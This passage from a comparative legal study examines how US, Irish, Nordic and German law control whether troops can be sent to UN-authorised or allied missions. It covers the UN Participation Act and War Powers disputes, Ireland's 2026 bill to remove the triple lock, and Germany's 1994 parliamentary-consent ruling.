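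All of that concerns what the Charter permits, not who in Washington may decide to act on it. Article 106 fits Korea particularly poorly because it calls for the five permanent members to consult one another, and in June 1950 one of them, the Soviet Union, had armed and advised North Korea.

His argument is stronger when he distinguishes the duty to supply troops from the power to send them. Claude Pepper told the Senate in 1945 that a President might send forces to fight alongside other nations, as in China during the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, but could not by himself bind the country to hold forces ready for the Council. On this view, Congress insisted on approving the agreements because they would commit American units in advance, perhaps for decades, whereas sending existing troops to one war would not. The distinction explains why senators in 1945 talked far more about raising armies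 than about declaring war.

Turner is also more convincing on section 7. The 1949 debates were about allowances and technicians, and nobody mentioned combat. If Congress had just forbidden the President to fight for the UN, somebody would probably have noticed in June 1950, but Turner finds no member who raised it in the debates right after the deployment. Fisher can still rely on the wording of section 7, but it only limits what the section itself authorises and does not forbid anything outside it.

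In *To the Co-Editors in Chief*, Turner conceded that Fisher "makes a persuasive case" and claimed only that the evidence for the opposite conclusion was at least as strong. The tone of his long article suggests a stronger claim.

### Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution

Congress returned to the argument from duty in 1973, after Vietnam, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. The statute is best known for its time limits. A President who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally end their involvement within 60 days, or 90 if military necessity requires it, unless Congress approves.

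Under section 8 of the War Powers Resolution, nobody may infer authority to send American forces into hostilities from any treaty, past or future, unless Congress has passed legislation to implement the treaty. That legislation must specifically authorise the use of forces in hostilities and state that it is meant as authorisation under the Resolution. The same test applies to ordinary statutes, including appropriations. If section 8 had been law in 1950, neither the UN Charter nor the money and conscripts Congress later supplied would have counted as consent to the war in Korea.

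The Participation Act does not contain the required statement, because Congress passed it 28 years before the requirement existed. If the United States and the Council signed an Article 43 agreement, Congress would be wise to include the statement in the resolution approving it. Otherwise a President who answered a call for troops could claim that section 6 excused him from asking Congress, and his opponents could reply that the 60-day clock was running. The later statute, which set that clock, would probably prevail.

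Under section 8, assigning American personnel to command, coordinate or accompany foreign forces in hostilities also counts as sending American forces into hostilities. A single American officer attached to another country's battalion can therefore trigger the statute. But Congress exempted joint headquarters that already existed under the Charter or earlier treaties, which covered the UN Command in Korea and NATO.

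Section 8 has one large gap, because Congress also declared that nothing in the Resolution was meant to alter the President's constitutional authority. Section 8 rules out a claim that the President's power comes from the Charter. But he can still argue that his power comes from the Constitution and that the Charter merely gives him a good reason to use it, so he is inferring nothing from a treaty.

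### The Gulf War vote

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and on 29 November the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out if it had not left by 15 January. The United States was already moving several hundred thousand troops to Saudi Arabia. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, told a Senate committee that the President needed no further authority from Congress to use them.

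The lawyers divided much as they had over Korea. Thomas Franck and Faiza Patel, writing in the *American Journal of International Law* in January 1991, defended the idea of a UN police action. They argued that the Charter had replaced the old practice of war between states with collective enforcement, that the constitutional power to declare war applied to the old practice, and that the Senate had accepted this when it approved the Charter. In their view, the failure of Article 43 removed one means of enforcement, but the Council could still authorise states to act, and a President who joined such an action was not starting a war in the constitutional sense.

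Michael Glennon, a former legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, replied in the same issue that the Charter left each country's constitutional processes in place. The exemption in section 6 covered only forces in an approved agreement, so without one the President still needed a vote in Congress. Fisher cited Glennon's article four years later in his own reading of the Act.

Franck and Patel better understood what many senators hoped for in 1945, but they relied heavily on that history. Those senators assumed that Congress would approve the forces in advance. Without that approval, Franck and Patel's argument would let a President send half a million troops to fight another state's army because the Security Council, made up of fifteen governments including his own, had voted for it. Glennon's argument requires only the text of section 6 and the ordinary meaning of war.

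A federal judge came close to deciding the question in December 1990. Fifty-four members of Congress had sued to stop President Bush from attacking Iraq without a congressional vote. Judge Harold Greene dismissed the case as premature because Congress as a whole had not taken a position, but he rejected the government's claim that the President alone could decide whether an offensive on that scale was a war.

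Bush then asked Congress for its support, and on 12 January 1991 both houses authorised him to use force "pursuant to" the Council's resolution, the Senate by only 52 to 47. Congress included the statement that section 8 requires. When Bush signed the measure, he said his request did not mean he had needed Congress's approval. The vote is still the best model for combining the two institutions, with the Council giving permission under international law and Congress under domestic law. Congress tied its consent to a particular resolution, so another war would have required a new vote.

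### The Council's credibility as an American interest

After 1991 the Justice Department built on the State Department's argument based on the national interest. Its Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice is authoritative within the executive branch, quoted the 1950 memorandum in a 1992 opinion on Somalia. The office applied the same reasoning to Bosnia in 1995 and Haiti in 2004, counting the credibility of the Council's decisions among the national interests that could support deploying troops without a vote in Congress.

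The executive branch's fullest legal statement came with Libya. On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Qadhafi's army prepared to retake Benghazi, the Security Council voted 10 to 0, with five abstentions, to authorise force to protect civilians. American strikes began two days later. *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) records the advice the Office of Legal Counsel gave before the strikes. To go ahead without a vote in Congress, the operation had to serve a sufficiently important national interest, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" had to fall short of a war in the constitutional sense.

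The Justice Department's lawyers argued that the Libya operation served the national interest in regional stability and in the Council's credibility. Qadhafi had ignored the Council's demand for a ceasefire, and President Obama said that inaction would have shown its writ to be "little more than empty words". The lawyers also argued that the operation was not a war, because the plan was for air strikes with no ground troops, apart from possible rescue missions, and the risk of American casualties was low. They had earlier decided that sending about 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994, and about the same number to Bosnia, did not amount to war. In their view, only long and substantial fighting that put American forces in serious danger would normally count as war.

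The lawyers wrote that the Council's resolution was not a precondition for the President's action and did not oblige him to act. He was merely entitled to take its findings into account. This keeps the reasoning outside section 8, but it also means that the Council's vote does not replace a vote in Congress, because on this theory the President needed neither.

Relying on the credibility interest is partly circular, and Taft objected to something similar in 1945. A President can have his representative vote for a resolution and then tell Congress that the nation's interest in upholding it justifies the use of force. Other governments have to agree, because the Council needs nine votes and no veto, but Congress does not. The closest Congress came to agreeing in March 2011 was a Senate resolution, passed by unanimous consent, that urged the Council to consider a no-fly zone but did not authorise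 the President to do anything.

The interest also has no obvious limit. Whenever the Council authorises force and its target resists, the Council's credibility is at stake, whether the target is a militia or a large army. The outcome then depends on the second half of the test, and on the executive's own forecast of how long and how dangerous the fighting will be. In Libya, the fighting lasted longer than forecast. The United States handed the operation to NATO at the end of March but was still taking part when the 60 days ran out in May.

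Fisher told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 2011 that the administration was wrong to claim "authorization" from the Council or from NATO, and wrong to deny that the operation was a war or involved hostilities (*Libya and War Powers*, 2011). He has argued elsewhere that treaties cannot transfer Congress's powers to an outside body. Harold Koh, the State Department's Legal Adviser, testified on the same day that the operation complied with the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution, and stressed that his position was "carefully limited to the facts" (*Libya and War Powers*, 2011). Fisher is right to reject the claim of authorization from the Council or NATO, but the Office of Legal Counsel had not really made that claim. Its lawyers relied on the Constitution, so Fisher has to refute their constitutional argument.

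New historical work on Korea may weaken executive lawyers' case for acting without a vote in Congress, because so much of that case is precedent. *The Gloss of War*, a law review article, contends that these lawyers still rely on the 1950 account of the war, which historians have since revised. In the newer account, Truman misread the conflict, and his advisers did not seriously consider Congress's role until Americans were fighting. If past practice is evidence of what the Constitution means, it ought to matter whether a past President thought about the question. Defenders of the practice can answer that Congress knew what Truman had done and funded the war anyway.

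The executive has recently relied less on the Council. The Council did not authorise the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which President Trump reported to Congress as an exercise of his own constitutional powers and a defence of Israel. Nor did it authorise the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. It did authorise an international stabilisation force for Gaza in November 2025, in a resolution drafted by the United States, but the administration said it would not send American troops into Gaza, so the question of whether the resolution could replace a vote in Congress did not arise. The Iran and Venezuela operations broadly fit the theory behind the Libya opinion, since a President without a Council resolution can rely on another national interest if the resolution is only one of several possible interests.

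### What section 6 leaves standing

The text of section 6 weakens the argument from duty most. If the Charter alone had obliged and empowered the President to give troops to the Council, Congress would have had no reason to demand a vote on the agreements, and Truman would have had no reason to promise one. The police-action argument is slightly stronger, since section 6 does not mention war. But that argument answers only the objection that Congress must declare war. Congress's powers to raise, govern and fund armies, on which senators had mostly relied in 1945, apply whether troops are used for policing or for war.

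Fisher's reading goes too far in one respect. Section 6 covers forces made available "to the Security Council", and Truman never put the American troops in Korea at the Council's disposal. An American general commanded them on the President's orders. One opponent of the war complained, in a speech reprinted by Teaching American History, that they had gone in "as American forces, under the command of American officers". Section 6 gave Truman no authority to send them, but it is hard to see how he violated it. The stronger argument against him is that the Constitution bars any President from beginning a war of that size alone, whatever the Act says or omits.

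The interest argument is unaffected because it rests on powers outside the Act. The Act cannot determine whether the President holds those powers.

Suppose the Council asked today for 15,000 American infantry for enforcement under Chapter VII. If they fought under an American general in a coalition, Turner would let the President send them without a vote in Congress, Fisher would require one, and the Justice Department's answer would depend on how long and how bloody the fighting was likely to be. If they served under a UN force commander, Fisher and Turner would disagree much less. Turner accepts that Congress almost universally assumed the President could not add American troops to the UN's own force without its approval, and he reads the State Department's 1949 testimony the same way. Section 7 would not authorize sending 15,000 soldiers, or even one soldier to fight. So the two scholars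 who disagree most sharply about Korea both give Congress a say before American combat troops come under UN control. The Justice Department took a different view in 1996, when Congress tried to write that rule into law.

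## Irish and Nordic laws on serving with UN forces, from the 1950s to 2026

The United States never made the agreements that section 6 of the UN Participation Act authorized, but several small states sent soldiers to serve with the UN in the 1950s. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland contributed to the force that the General Assembly sent to Suez in 1956, and Irish officers went to Lebanon as unarmed observers in 1958. The Charter has no article on peacekeeping, so each of these states had to decide which kinds of UN service its law should permit.

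### Ireland's 1960 Act and the Congo

The first Irish battalion flew to the Congo in July 1960. By the end of the year the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, had passed the Defence (Amendment) (No. 2) Act 1960, which set standing rules for such deployments. The Act allowed Irish contingents to serve abroad in an "International United Nations Force", defined as one established by the Security Council or the General Assembly for "duties of a police character". All but the smallest armed contingents also needed the approval of the Dáil, the lower house.

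American senators had made the same comparison with the police in 1945, and it proved no more accurate in Africa. In September 1961 an Irish company of about 150 men fought for several days at Jadotville against a much larger Katangese force before surrendering. The phrase in the Act described the UN's purpose in setting up a force, so it did not protect the soldiers if the mission later turned violent.

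The restriction to policing duties became an obstacle in 1993, when the UN wanted Irish troops for Somalia. The Security Council had given that mission enforcement powers from the start, which were hard to describe as policing, so the Oireachtas dropped the restriction in the Defence (Amendment) Act 1993. Under the same reform, members of the permanent force who joined before 1 July 1993 still cannot be ordered abroad with an international force unless they volunteer, while later recruits must go if sent.

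### Macedonia, 2003

After 1993 the law still required the UN to have "established" the force, and that requirement kept Ireland out of the European Union's first military operation. The EU took over a small NATO mission in Macedonia on 31 March 2003, at the Macedonian government's request, with some 350 lightly armed soldiers. Every other EU member took part except Denmark, which had opted out of EU defence cooperation.

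In Resolution 1371 of September 2001, the UN Security Council expressed strong support for a multinational security presence in Macedonia. But the resolution did not establish one, and the Irish government concluded that it did not satisfy the Defence Acts.

Ireland stayed out of the EU operation in Macedonia because of one verb in its own statute, which the Oireachtas changed in 2006. Irish ministers often cite Macedonia as proof that a great power can veto Irish deployments, but no permanent member vetoed the EU operation. China had vetoed the renewal of an earlier UN force there in February 1999, soon after Macedonia recognised Taiwan.

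Since the Defence (Amendment) Act 2006, a force has qualified if a resolution of the Security Council or the General Assembly established, mandated, authorised, endorsed, supported, approved or otherwise sanctioned it. Resolution 1371 would very probably have met that test. The case is therefore a better argument for the 2006 reform than for abolishing the UN condition now.

### The three locks in order

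Suppose the Irish government wants to send 200 soldiers to a new EU mission. Its lawyers first look for a UN resolution that at least supports the force. Without one, the plan fails, even if the cabinet and the whole Dáil favour it. If there is a resolution, the cabinet must still approve the deployment and the Dáil must pass a resolution of its own. The soldiers may leave Ireland to assemble with the rest of the force before the Dáil votes, but they may not deploy with it until the Dáil approves.

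The Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) connects this triple lock's figure of 12 people only with the Dáil vote. On that reading, ten soldiers joining an armed international force would need no vote but would still need a UN mandate and the cabinet's approval. Politicians and newspapers usually describe the whole lock as applying to deployments of more than 12 people, which is slightly misleading. The government can send people abroad for other purposes, such as training or humanitarian work, without a mandate or a vote.

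The lock concerns the mandate and leaves command aside. Irish soldiers have served under NATO commanders in the Council-authorised force in Kosovo.

### What the 2026 Bill would change

Helen McEntee, Minister for both Defence and Foreign Affairs, presented a bill on 16 June 2026 to remove the UN condition. The Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026* (2026) keeps the verbs used in 2006 but changes the sanctioning body from the UN to any "international organisation". The term covers the UN, the EU, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and any other regional body that operates consistently with the UN Charter and international law. NATO is not named but would presumably qualify. The Bill does not specify who decides whether a body meets the test, so in practice the government would make the first judgement.

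The force must also have a permitted purpose, which can be peacekeeping, peace enforcement or conflict prevention consistent with the Charter's principles.

| | 1960 Act as passed | Law since 2006 | Bill as presented in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose backing the force needs | Security Council or General Assembly | Security Council or General Assembly | UN, EU, OSCE or another qualifying regional body |
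| What that body must have done | Established the force, for police duties | Established, supported or otherwise sanctioned it | Established, supported or otherwise sanctioned it |
| Largest contingent without a Dáil vote | 12 | 12 | 50 |

The official reason for the limit of 50 is that a platoon with its drivers, signallers and other support is about that size. The limit applies to each contingent, and the Bill does not cap the number of such contingents in one mission. A government could therefore argue that two groups of 50, sent separately, needed no Dáil vote. Ministers would have to tell the parliamentary defence committee about each small deployment, but only afterwards. Once the Dáil has approved a larger contingent, its replacements need no new vote, and the Bill sets no expiry date for the approval.

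According to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on Defence and National Security publishes report on pre-legislative scrutiny* (2025), the committee did not recommend removing the triple lock. If it were removed, the committee wanted an independent body to review the legality of every deployment with an international force beforehand, publish its findings and repeat the review during the mission. The Bill as presented does not provide for such a body. Instead, the minister would report to the Dáil once a year with his or her own assessment of whether each force was still serving its permitted purpose.

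The Dáil approved the Bill in principle on 21 October by 79 votes to 71. The government had imposed a time limit on the debate, which lasted about three and a half hours, according to Reilly in *Triple lock vote*. Most of the opposition walked out of both houses on 1 December over what they saw as another attempt to cut debate short. The committee finished its line-by-line work the next day, and the report stage, when the Dáil could next amend the text, was due the following week. The Seanad, the upper house, had yet to consider the Bill, so the triple lock was still law in early December 2026.

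### Does the Security Council decide where Irish soldiers go?

The Irish government's main argument for scrapping the triple lock concerns the UN Security Council. In the Government of Ireland's *Minister's speech from debate on the Seanad Private Members Motion* (2026), the Minister for Defence called the position of the Council's five permanent members "not acceptable". The Irish Times' *Opposition TDs call for referendum on proposed scrapping of triple lock* (2026) reported that McEntee told the defence committee in November that the Council had not established a new UN mission since 2014.

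Since 2006, Irish law has allowed troops to join a force that the UN Security Council authorises but the UN does not run. Such a force satisfies the UN requirement in Ireland's "triple lock" on sending troops abroad. The Council has authorised several of these forces since 2014, including the Gaza stabilisation force in November 2025, and Ireland could lawfully have joined any of them after a vote in the Dáil.

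Lebanon better supports the government's case for repealing the triple lock. Irish soldiers have served for decades in the UN's force there, which will close on 31 December 2026. The United States made clear that it would not accept another ordinary renewal, and in August 2025 the Security Council agreed unanimously to one final extension. Reilly described this as a US veto, but the United States never had to cast one. Ireland was preparing to send a last battalion of 294 soldiers. Repeal would not save the mission, since the Council can close a UN force whatever Irish law provides. But if the EU set up a successor force at Lebanon's invitation without a UN resolution, Ireland could not join it under the present law, and any permanent member could veto such a resolution.

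Opponents answer that the General Assembly has no veto and that its support already satisfies the Irish statute. They are right about the law, and the Assembly created the Suez force in 1956. But diplomats told The Irish Times that this route is far-fetched today (*‘Nail in the coffin of Irish neutrality’ or global reality check*, 2026). A large majority of UN members would have to act on a matter that the Security Council has left alone, which they have rarely done where troops are involved.

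The objection that gets the most attention concerns neutrality. Karen Devine of Dublin City University expects the government to send troops to take sides in wars. Ben Tonra of University College Dublin replies that Ireland "will be as neutral after the triple lock as it was before". If neutrality means staying out of military alliances, the Bill does not affect it, and the Constitution separately bars Ireland from joining an EU common defence and from taking part in a war without the Dáil's assent. But many Irish people also understand neutrality as a promise that their soldiers will go abroad only for the UN. Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (prime minister), once called the triple lock "central to our neutrality" and now has to explain why neutrality will survive without it.

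Donnchadh Ó Laoghaire of Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, raised the related complaint that Irish voters are entitled to a referendum now. They rejected the EU's Nice and Lisbon treaties and then accepted them in second referendums, partly because the government had assured them that the triple lock would continue. Ministers have no legal duty to hold a referendum, since the lock is in ordinary legislation, but his argument that fairness requires one is harder to dismiss.

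The loss of an outside check seems to me a more serious objection than neutrality, judging by how the Bill went through the Dáil.

 

A government with a majority normally wins its votes. Fine Gael, one of the two main coalition parties, refused its members a free vote on the Bill, according to The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill won't change in a way that 'ties our hands'* (2026). Ministers who can count on their own members for the Bill can probably count on them for a deployment too, and the UN condition is the only one of the three locks they do not control.

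Catherine Callaghan, a Fine Gael TD (member of the Dáil) and former soldier, calls the condition an extra restriction that Ireland placed on itself, and says that the duty to obey international law will remain. That is true, but the present law also means the Dáil does not have to take the government's word about what international law allows. The condition is still a crude check, because a permanent member of the Security Council can block a sensible mission over an unrelated dispute, as China did in Macedonia, and a UN resolution does not guarantee that a mission is wise or safe.

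### The amendments of December 2026

The most important doubts came from Fianna Fáil, Martin's own party. Fourteen of its backbench TDs had signed a letter of concern in June. Willie O'Dea, a former defence minister, then proposed an amendment to replace the Council's approval with the General Assembly's, and nine colleagues supported him. McEntee rejected it, arguing in The Journal's *McEntee rejects Fianna Fáil rebels' Triple Lock 2.0* that any binding UN condition would deny Ireland "the absolute choice" over its troops and defeat the purpose of the Bill. She offered instead to require governments to "have regard to" any relevant Assembly resolution. Ministers would have to consider any such resolution but could go ahead without one.

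Reports of her other concession changed within days. On 1 December, The Irish Times' *Opposition walks out of Dáil* (2026) reported that one amendment was understood to require a UN mandate, apparently for deployments in general. Two days later, The Irish Times' *UN mandate will still be needed for Irish troops to be sent* (2026) described a narrower amendment that would explicitly require UN approval only for peace enforcement. The concession was enough for some of the doubters, and McNally (2026), in *12 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill*, reported that a dozen of them would support the legislation.

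The narrower amendment partly restates the UN Charter's rule for regional organisations in Article 53. Putting the rule in an Irish statute would still help, because a minister who ignored it would then break Irish law as well as international law. But the amendment would leave the permanent members with a veto over the most dangerous deployments, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a veto is unacceptable.

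Much would then depend on who decides what counts as enforcement. Peadar Tóibín, leader of the small party Aontú, fears that Irish troops in the planned EU mission in Lebanon could end up enforcing peace against Hizbullah. Head Topics' *Irish Peace Enforcement Troops Still Require UN Mandate Under New Defence Bill*, a digest of Irish Times reporting, describes the mission as possibly one of "force protection", which would need no UN mandate under the amended Bill. Unless the final text defines these terms, the government will decide which one applies before anyone knows how much fighting there will be.

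### The Nordic standby forces

The Nordic states also wanted to supply peacekeepers but wrote their limits differently. In the mid-1960s Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland each set aside volunteers, trained and equipped for UN service, whom their governments could offer at short notice. Sweden's share was two battalions. These standby forces were about as close as any state came to the Article 43 scheme. The large difference was that each government could refuse any request.

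Sweden put its arrangement into a statute in 1974. The later version, passed in 1992 and re-enacted in 2003, lets the government send up to 3,000 people at once on peacekeeping duty if the UN requests them or the OSCE decides on the mission. To send troops to enforce peace, the government must ask the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, to approve each case.

The Swedish constitution also allows the government to deploy forces to meet an international obligation that the Riksdag has approved. If Sweden signed an Article 43 agreement and the Riksdag approved it, the government could presumably answer the Council's calls without another vote, much as Congress intended for the President in section 6.

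Finland was more cautious about fighting, and its peacekeeping law, as amended in the 1990s, expressly ruled out peace enforcement. The Act on Military Crisis Management of 2006, which replaced that law, allowed more demanding operations but kept a ceiling of 2,000 people and the rule that they must volunteer. The President decides whether to take part, based on a proposal from the government, which must first consult parliament's foreign affairs committee. If the mission is especially demanding or has no Security Council mandate, the government must submit a report to the full parliament. Sweden has moved away from volunteers by making service abroad part of its professional soldiers' contracts since about 2010.

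Norway and Denmark relied more on their constitutions. Norway's constitution forbids transferring the country's forces to the service of foreign powers without parliament's consent, and Denmark's requires parliament's consent to use force against another state except in self-defence. Germany's Constitutional Court later derived a broader rule that parliament must consent to armed deployments in advance.

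### UN approval as permission, UN command as threat

In Sweden and Finland, a deployment is easier to approve at home if it has a UN mandate. In Ireland, no domestic procedure can authorize a deployment without one. American law does not require a mandate, and Lodge and Wheeler worried instead that an international body's call would replace a vote in Congress.

Size explains part of the difference between Ireland and the United States. An Irish government has no veto in the Security Council and can seldom mount a distant operation alone, so its soldiers will nearly always serve under somebody else's command. The debate in Dublin is therefore about whose cause they will serve. Paul Murphy of the left-wing party People Before Profit wants them to join only "blue helmet missions", meaning those under UN command. An American President can veto any Council mandate and has plenty of generals to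 lead the troops, so UN approval is optional and UN command looks like a loss of control.

Under the law of early December 2026, if an EU force with no UN resolution behind it asked for 200 soldiers, Ireland would have to refuse. Sweden could send them if the Riksdag agreed, and Finland could send volunteers after a report to parliament. If the force instead had a UN Security Council mandate for enforcement and a UN commander, Ireland could join after a vote in the Dáil. But if the UN then asked the United States for 200 infantry, the President would face the dispute over section 6 and a Congress that distrusts the commander.

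## Germany since 1990: the Constitutional Court requires the Bundestag's consent

Germany requires a separate parliamentary vote on each armed deployment, the rule Senator Wheeler wanted for the United States in 1945. The Constitutional Court created this requirement in 1994, as the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not state it. Until then, German lawyers had mostly argued about whether the country's soldiers could serve outside NATO territory at all.

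### Two articles and three deployments

Article 24(2) of the Basic Law dates from 1949, when West Germany had no army. Under it, the federation may join a "system of mutual collective security" to preserve peace and may accept limits on its sovereign powers. In *25 Jahre Rechtsprechung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu „Out of area“-Einsätzen der Bundeswehr*, a briefing for members of the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament), Zimmermann considers this provision alongside Article 87a, under which the federation raises armed forces "for defence". Since 1968, Article 87a(2) has allowed other uses of the forces only where the Basic Law expressly permits them. Because Article 24(2) does not mention troops, the two articles could be read as allowing Germany to belong to the UN but not to fight for it.

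West German governments held combat missions abroad to be unconstitutional until 1990, according to *Außer Kontrolle*, a critical essay from the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group. Helmut Kohl's government then abandoned this position without amending the Basic Law.

On 15 July 1992, Chancellor Helmut Kohl's cabinet sent a ship and some aircraft to the Adriatic, where NATO and the Western European Union (WEU), a smaller defence alliance, were monitoring the UN embargo on Yugoslavia. On 2 April 1993, it let German crew members fly in NATO AWACS radar aircraft helping to enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia. On 21 April, it assigned a contingent to the UN's own force in Somalia, to do supply and relief work in an area that the Secretary-General had declared pacified. The Social Democrats (SPD), then in opposition, challenged all three deployments in the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht).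 The Free Democrats (FDP) also challenged the AWACS flights, although they belonged to the governing coalition.

### Why Article 24(2) permits service under the UN

The Federal Constitutional Court (1994) began its reasoning in the judgment of 12 July 1994 (BVerfGE 90, 286) with Article 24(2). It held that if Germany may join a collective security system, it may also take on the tasks that typically come with membership, including service in UN forces with a mandate for coercion. Nolte (1994) supports this step in *Bundeswehreinsätze in kollektiven Sicherheitssystemen*, a commentary printed with the judgment, arguing that such a system cannot work unless at least its most important members are willing to supply troops.

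The judges dealt with Article 87a unanimously in a few sentences. They reasoned that Parliament added the restriction in 1968 mainly with the use of soldiers inside Germany in mind, and did not mean to cut back a power that had existed since 1949. The Court's evidence from 1948 is less convincing. The drafters of the Basic Law had rejected a Communist member's motion to stop any security system from demanding military help from Germany. But the motion made several points, as Nolte observes, so its rejection does not show which of them the drafters opposed.

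The Court also had to decide whether placing German units under foreign command transfers sovereign powers. Under Article 24(1), Germany can transfer such powers to an international body, but only by a statute that defines the transfer fairly precisely. Under Article 24(2), it merely accepts limits on them. In 1984 the Court had ruled that the government transferred sovereign powers when it allowed the US President to decide on launching medium-range missiles from German soil, even though Germany could withdraw the permission at any time. In 1994 it treated military command as a limit under Article 24(2). According to the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr (July 12, 1994)*, parliament's approval of membership in a collective security system also covers operations that the system conducts "under its own military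 command", provided that the founding treaty envisaged them. Germany therefore needs no special statute to put a battalion under a UN force commander.

Nolte doubts that the two rulings are consistent. A government can take back operational control in theory, but often cannot do so in practice during an operation, and the same was true of the missiles. He is right about the inconsistency, but the later ruling describes UN service better, because a state that lends a battalion keeps full command.

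### The tie over NATO's new tasks

The eight judges divided evenly on whether parliament should have voted on declarations that NATO and WEU ministers had issued from 1990, offering to help carry out Security Council decisions. Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires the legislature's approval for treaties that govern the federation's political relations, and the applicants argued that the declarations amounted to new treaties of this kind.

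Blätter's *Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Einsatz der Bundeswehr* reprints both opinions. Judges Klein, Graßhof, Kirchhof and Winter saw the declarations as non-binding statements of political intention. Judges Limbach, Böckenförde, Kruis and Sommer thought that the government had put the treaties "on wheels". In their view, repeated declarations followed by joint action could create an obligation without anyone noticing when it arose, and a vote would then come too late. Senator Taft had a similar worry about American votes in the Security Council.

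A tied court cannot find a violation, so the government won on this point. The defeat weakened the Bundestag less than it might have, because the same judgment gave it a vote on every armed mission arising from the alliances' new tasks.

### A rule found in history

The Court derived the requirement of a Bundestag vote from German constitutional history and from several articles on other subjects. Under the constitution of 1871, the Kaiser needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, to declare war unless an enemy attacked. A reform of 28 October 1918 also required the consent of the Reichstag, the elected parliament. The Weimar constitution required a statute to declare war. In 1956, soon after West Germany rearmed, parliament inserted Article 59a, which reserved to the Bundestag the decision that a "state of defence" existed. Lawyers at the time understood that the forces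 could not go into action without that decision.

Parliament repealed Article 59a in 1968, but the Court did not think it had meant to give up control over the forces. In the Court's account, the legislators regarded other military operations as a theoretical possibility and saw no need to regulate them. The Court also relied on the provisions on the defence committee, which has the powers of a committee of inquiry, on the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, and on the budget, which must show the size and basic structure of the forces. It inferred from all this that the Basic Law treats the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, as a "parliamentary army", and that armed deployments therefore need the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance.

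Most of the history concerns declarations of war. The reform of October 1918 came less than two weeks before the monarchy fell, and the Court conceded that the Weimar government could repel an attack without a statute. Hufeld (2020), in *25 Jahre wehrverfassungsrechtlicher Parlamentsvorbehalt*, writes that the Court's appeal to 1918 finally ended an unhappy opposing tradition. That may be a fair account of what the judges achieved, but it also suggests that there was more than one tradition to rely on.

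Nolte objects that a court cannot simply keep a repealed article in force as a rule of procedure, and that parliament had changed the procedure in 1968 by requiring a two-thirds majority to declare a state of defence. The articles on parliamentary control could equally support the opposite conclusion, that the drafters listed the powers they wanted the Bundestag to have and left out this one. He calls the textual basis "rather tenuous" but accepts the result. If the Court had left the decision to the cabinet, the Basic Law would have regulated the defence of Germany in detail and distant wars hardly at all. Making Germany wait for a constitutional amendment would have defeated the purpose of Article 24(2). Nolte thinks the judges chose the least bad course, which seems right, though it required them to do much of the constitution-makers' work.

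Lawyers call the Bundestag's consent "constitutive", meaning that an armed deployment is unlawful without it. The Bundestag can give consent by a simple majority. It may refuse a mission but cannot order one. Once it has agreed, the government settles the practical details with the UN or the alliance. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must bring the matter to the Bundestag at once and recall the troops if the Bundestag demands it.

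The judges required a Bundestag vote for forces acting under Security Council resolutions, whether or not the troops have enforcement powers and whatever the command structure. They rejected the distinction that Swedish law draws between peacekeeping and enforcement because the two had become hard to separate in practice, and because UN troops could already claim self-defence when resisting anyone who forcibly obstructed their mission. The German rule is also broader than the American War Powers Resolution, which depends on actual or imminent hostilities. It exempts only relief work that keeps soldiers out of armed operations.

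All three deployments had broken the new rule because the cabinet had ordered them without asking the Bundestag. On 22 July the Bundestag met to consider the judgment and the Adriatic and Bosnian missions (Deutscher Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 12/240*, 1994). It gave its consent ten days after the Court had required it.

### The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005

The Court left the details to legislation, which the Bundestag took almost eleven years to pass. Under the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2005), the government's request for consent must state the mission, its area and legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but cannot amend it.

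Suppose the government wants to send up to 500 soldiers to a UN force for a year, but most members of the Bundestag would accept only 300. They cannot amend the request, but they can reject it and wait for another, or persuade ministers to lower the figure before submitting it. The ban on amendments favours the government in the chamber but gives its own backbenchers a reason to bargain early. If the Bundestag approves a ceiling of 500, the government needs a new vote to send 600.

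| Type of deployment | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Ordinary armed mission | Consent before it begins |
| Small mission of low intensity, such as individual soldiers in a UN operation | Consent counts as given after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members demand that the Bundestag take it up |
| Extension of a mission without changes | The same seven-day procedure is available |
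| Emergency, or a rescue that public debate would endanger | A request immediately afterwards; the mission must end if the Bundestag refuses |
| Humanitarian aid, with weapons only for self-defence and no fighting expected | No consent |
| Planning and preparation | No consent |

In the 630-seat Bundestag elected in 2025, 32 members can stop the seven-day procedure and force a decision by the whole house. The procedure cannot be used for participation in a war, however few soldiers Germany sends.

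Under section 8, the Bundestag can withdraw its consent at any time. The 1994 judgment had left this unclear. Nolte had argued for such a power, citing Somalia, where German troops were sent to supply other troops. Those troops never arrived, and the Germans were given different work. He also thought that members who could withdraw their consent would grant broader mandates, so fewer disputes over the wording would reach the Court. If the Bundestag withdraws its consent to a UN mission, the government must still give the UN adequate notice, so the troops would not normally leave immediately after the vote.

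### When a flight becomes an armed deployment

Applying the consent rule requires deciding what counts as a deployment of armed forces. In early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, NATO sent AWACS aircraft with German crew members to watch the airspace of Turkey, Iraq's neighbour. The German government described the flights as routine surveillance over an ally's territory and did not ask for the Bundestag's consent. The FDP, by then in opposition, sued again.

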